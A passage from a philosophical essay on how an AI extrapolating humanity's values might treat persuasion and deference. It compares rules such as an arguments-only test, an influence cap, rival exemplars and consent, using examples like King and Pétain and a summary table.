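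To apply this rule, the AI has to predict what a listener would have thought after a speech that nobody gave. An AI that can predict how people would grow up together could presumably do this too, but the designer would have to specify how good that speech should be. That is hard because King could not have argued for slavery with conviction unless he had been a different man.

The test also excludes nearly all testimony. Tess trusts her friend, so she would have believed the opposite if her friend had said it. If the friend is right 90% of the time, Tess will be right 90% of the time and still fail the test. The test varies what the speaker says without accounting for how unlikely a reliable speaker would be to say the opposite. A designer could instead check whether the friend would have called eating meat wrong if it weren't, but the AI would already need to know whether it is wrong.

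Some bad influences pass the test because they work in only one direction. Kelters describes Annie and Bernard, who each give a tenth of their income to charity and think they should give a fifth. Annie watches accurate news reports about the people her money would help, while Bernard listens to a charismatic crowd chanting "yay charity!" Both end up giving a fifth, but Kelters thinks Bernard's method is in some way worse. A crowd chanting against charity would probably not have moved Bernard, so he passes the test. A man who already half despises foreigners would also pass it after listening to a demagogue. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and it persuades through its content. An altruist who reads it will afterwards believe that it helped her see the truth.

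Kelters offers a better standard for Bernard's case. An influence is legitimate in its method only if it shows the listener a reason for the change and that reason produces the change. Emotion is acceptable when it connects the reason to the change. Kelters illustrates this with two versions of Huckleberry Finn, only the first of whom responds to a reason. The first is moved by Jim's suffering, as in the novel. The second arrives late at an abolitionist meeting, misses the speeches, and helps Jim because the closing chant stirred him.

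This standard still admits the woman's selected crime reports. Kelters accepts that, saying that an influence is better the more of the relevant reality it shows, but declines to say how much is enough. To apply the standard, the AI would also need a view about which facts are reasons for which values, which is partly what an extrapolation is meant to find out.

### Deference as a placeholder

Callard's aspirants rely on a mentor in this way. Howell and Hills would have little to object to, since the deference ends.

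Terry Price argues that even a persuader who gives reasons may get people to defer, because he wants them to accept his view, whereas a teacher can help students think without fixing their conclusion in advance. Galley replies by distinguishing two kinds of deference. In blunt deference, the speaker tells you to believe something because of some fact, without expecting you to see why the fact supports it. Galley denies that this comes from persuasion at all. In subtle deference, the speaker expects you to see the connection but leaves you no room to argue back. You still use your reason, but the speaker has an "authoritative air" and treats you as someone who receives reasons and never offers any.

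A placeholder rule would need a test of whether the listener had come to understand, perhaps by asking her about the mussels. A blunt deferrer would fail, but a subtle deferrer might pass easily, because she knows the explanation well and has never heard anyone challenge it. The rule would work better if it also required the listener to have argued back and heard the replies.

People are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. A veteran who took Pétain's word in 1940 could have collected plenty of arguments for Vichy by 1941 and explained them fluently. The AI could check whether the same arguments would have convinced someone like him who had not first deferred to Pétain. This would in effect apply the arguments-only rule at the end of the process, after the exemplar or adviser has got him interested.

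The rule is hard on people like Peter, who may never grasp what his housemates see. If his time runs out before he does, he goes back to thinking that a sexist candidate is harmless, and he is worse off than if he could have gone on trusting them. The designer could let him keep the belief he took from them and act on it, but not count it when working out what humanity wants.

People would also need to avoid spreading views they hold on trust. In DeGroot's model, a person's opinion influences her neighbours just as much when she has temporarily adopted it from someone else as when she understands it. If Tess tells three colleagues that eating meat is wrong while she is still looking for reasons, they may repeat it to others before she finds any. She could instead ask them whether it is wrong.

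### Rival exemplars

One rule is that people should encounter more than one exemplar, because a follower who knows only one has no one to compare that person with. Zagzebski comes closest to this rule, since she wants people to test their admiration against other people's and to learn from exemplars outside their own communities.

Adding rival exemplars divides influence among the exemplars but doesn't necessarily return any to their followers. Suppose the nurse's admirers, who gave her 0.6 of their attention, now give 0.1 each to her and five rivals, and each of the six exemplars keeps 0.8 for herself, as the nurse did. Each exemplar's influence weight falls to 0.125 from the nurse's 0.75, but the six together still have 0.75, and the thousand admirers' own starting values still count for only a quarter. This is a great improvement if the exemplars disagree, but if they share a fault, as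 the admired men of Athens shared slave-owning, the group will pick it up almost as surely as from one person.

An extrapolation could help an Athenian by showing her people from other countries and centuries. The AI would need to know whom each person already admires and whose lives would strike that person as possible models, and it would need a principle for choosing the rivals. Presenting a segregationist preacher beside King as an equally serious candidate makes segregation look more respectable than it is, but leaving the preacher out means the AI has already decided which of them is good. The order in which the AI presents people matters too. Carlsmith suspects that someone who learns the same things in a different order may arrive at very different values.

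Showing rivals may also be a little insulting. If Edith had just begun to admire the nurse and someone produced five alternatives, she could fairly suspect that they didn't trust her judgement. That comes close to meeting Tsai's conditions for paternalism. It would be less insulting if everybody were routinely shown rivals.

### A cap

The best argument for capping each person's influence is Golub and Jackson's result that a growing group finds the truth only if its largest influence weight shrinks towards zero. Applying a cap also doesn't require judging reasons. The AI could measure the nurse's weight by rerunning the extrapolation with a different starting opinion for her and seeing how far the outcome moved.

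Suppose the limit is 1%, which in a group of 1,001 is about ten times an equal share. If the nurse still gives 0.8 of her attention to her own opinion, her admirers can give her at most about 0.002 of theirs, instead of 0.6. If she gives her own opinion no weight, they can give her about 0.01. These figures stay the same if the admirers also listen to one another. So when everyone admires the same person, a limit low enough to matter in effect requires them to ignore her.

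The same measurement would count against a mathematician who had found a proof, because if she had started with the opposite opinion she might never have looked for it. A cap would therefore hold back the people who have most to teach, and it would make it harder for one person to correct a prejudice that everyone else shares. The cap also does nothing about influence from before the extrapolation. If a preacher has already converted ten thousand people, each of them arrives with his view as a starting opinion, and none of them exceeds the limit.

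Galley's work suggests a further objection, that shielding people from a persuader can be as disrespectful as exposing them to one. In one example, David, a professor, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has evidence that might change her mind, but he doesn't share it because he thinks she is incapable of weighing it. Galley considers this paternalistic. A designer who limits King's influence because audiences can't be trusted with him is treating them as David treats Rebecca. But a limit that applies to everybody, like a cap on campaign spending, need not imply a low opinion of any particular listener.

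### Letting people choose the rule

Yudkowsky's proposal already leans this way, since he wants the AI to work out which desires people would want counted. Marshall supports this by arguing that if somebody understands what may happen and rationally consents to persuasion by any means, it may be permissible to use even underhanded tricks on her. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, likewise argues that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against a person's will. On this view, it is up to Carl whether the speaker's influence on him should count.

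Kelters gives a case that counts against relying on consent. Linda knows that a cult will deprive her of sleep and put her under intense social pressure until she mindlessly repeats its creed. She joins anyway, because the cult offers free healthcare to its members' families and her daughter needs an operation she can't afford. Linda is thinking clearly when she consents, but something awful still happens to her. Her consent shows that she thought joining was worth it, but it doesn't make the cult's method a good way to acquire values. People choosing a rule for an extrapolation could also have ulterior motives, such as wanting their own hero to win.

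The proposal also doesn't say at what stage of idealisation people should give their consent. Carlsmith's essay is relevant here because he examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value, and looks for a way to choose the idealising procedure.

One option is a procedure that is neutral between people's attitudes, and the most promising candidate is to give everyone full information. Carlsmith doubts that this settles enough. To hold all the relevant facts, he would need a mind so vast that he calls it "galaxy Joe", and galaxy Joe might want a universe full of something he couldn't explain to the present Joe. If idealised attitudes are what make things valuable, there is no independent answer to check galaxy Joe against, so nobody can say whether he has seen something precious or gone wrong. Full information also doesn't settle how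 to weigh two conflicting values, and a designer would still have to decide whether Carl should hear the speech before or after the opposing arguments.

Another option is to use the procedure that people favour now. But people are often torn about how to make up their minds, and some favour procedures that would keep them ignorant permanently. This option would also protect their present opinions about procedures from criticism, even if they would later see those opinions as mistakes.

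The remaining rule on the list is to use the procedure people would favour once idealised. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by voting under the best system. He adds that a procedure can too easily lead people to approve of it. If someone brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, you might well believe afterwards that the brainwashing had shown you what matters.

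The nurse's group shows how this would happen with personal influence. Suppose its members must decide whether to adopt the 1% cap, and they rate it from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). The nurse starts at 0 and her thousand admirers at 1. If they deliberate without a cap, using the same weights as before, they all end up at 0.25 and reject the cap. If they deliberate under it, they end up at 0.99 and keep it. So the group endorses whichever arrangement it deliberates under, even though its members start with the same opinions in both cases.

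Carlsmith suggests a partial solution. Different idealised versions of a person may disagree about a great deal and still agree that she shouldn't devote her life to eating bricks, just as people who can't settle on a voting system may all reject one under which everybody loses horribly. Similarly, a designer could run the extrapolation under each of the other five rules and act only where the results agree. This would catch conclusions that depend on one speaker. It wouldn't catch a prejudice that everybody held from the start, and the results would still depend on the designer's choice of the five rules.

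Carlsmith concludes that no idealised self has authority over him unless he grants it. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. One person can treat imagined selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each, but billions of people can't each refuse the outcome of a single extrapolation. Whoever starts the extrapolation has to pick a rule before anyone in it can be consulted, and none of the six rules limits the influence this gives them over everyone's values.

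### The rules applied to six cases

In this table, "King's audience" means listeners who, like the man in Flanigan's example, held racist views until they heard King. "Pétain's admirers" means people who moved towards his politics because of his record at Verdun. The last rule has two rows because the answer depends on when people choose.

| Rule | Arjun | Tess | Edith | Carl | King's audience | Pétain's admirers |
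|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | In | Out | Out | Out | King's arguments only | Out |
| Opposite test | In | Out | Her concern in, her view on meat doubtful | In if the calf moved him, out if the voice did | Depends on the listener | Probably out |
| Placeholder | In | For now | For now | For now | For now | For now |
| Rival exemplars | In | In | Diluted | Diluted | Diluted | Diluted |
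| Cap | In | In | In | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Own choice, made beforehand | In | In | In | Out | Out | In |
| Own choice, made afterwards | In | In | In | In | In | In |

Some of these entries are guesses about people's psychology. Edith would hardly have admired a cruel landlady, so her concern for animals passes the opposite test. But if an equally kind nurse had eaten bacon every morning, Edith might never have questioned meat.

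Letting people choose who may influence them works worst. Asking them afterwards excludes nobody, because everyone approves by then. Asking them beforehand would exclude King and admit Pétain, because the racist would have refused to let King change his mind and the veterans would have been proud to follow their general. People consent most readily to influence from those they already trust, which favours whoever holds their trust when the process begins.

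The cap and the rival exemplars treat King and Pétain alike, because both rules limit the good one person can do about as much as the damage. Only the rules that depend on reasons can distinguish the two men. King's arguments would hold up without his name attached, and a listener who started by trusting him could later explain what is wrong with racism. Pétain's courage at Verdun was not an argument for dictatorship. But these rules also require the most judgement from the AI about what counts as a reason, and an AI with bad judgement could confidently admit Pétain and exclude King.

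Excluding an influence also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. If the process discards King's influence on the racist, the man becomes racist again. He presumably picked up his racism from the people around him, and would have absorbed other views just as readily if he had grown up among different people. His old view therefore does no better on the opposite test than his new one. Carlsmith notes that people become attached to their home town and family in much the same way. Applying the test only to new influences protects old prejudices, but applying it to starting values as well may leave people with hardly any values.

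The placeholder rule works better here because a designer can apply it to both old and new values without deleting either. The racist's old view and his new one would both be provisional until he could defend one of them against somebody who disagreed. Tess would have to find reasons for giving up meat, but she would also have to find reasons for eating it, which she has never done. Values that nobody can give reasons for, such as love for one's own children, would need an exemption, and it would be hard to write one that a racist couldn't claim for his love of his own race.

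Combining the placeholder rule with a cap would fix some of the faults of each. The cap would apply only to views that people hold on trust, and would lift as people came to understand those views. The mathematician could then convince everybody, once they had followed her proof. The nurse could teach her admirers to notice an empty bowl, and her view on meat would spread as fast as they could explain it and answer objections to it. Pétain's authority would stay capped for as long as Verdun was his followers' only reason to trust him. The combination would work least well against a leader whose followers are clever enough to supply him with arguments, because the AI would have to distinguish the reasons that persuaded them from those they found afterwards.
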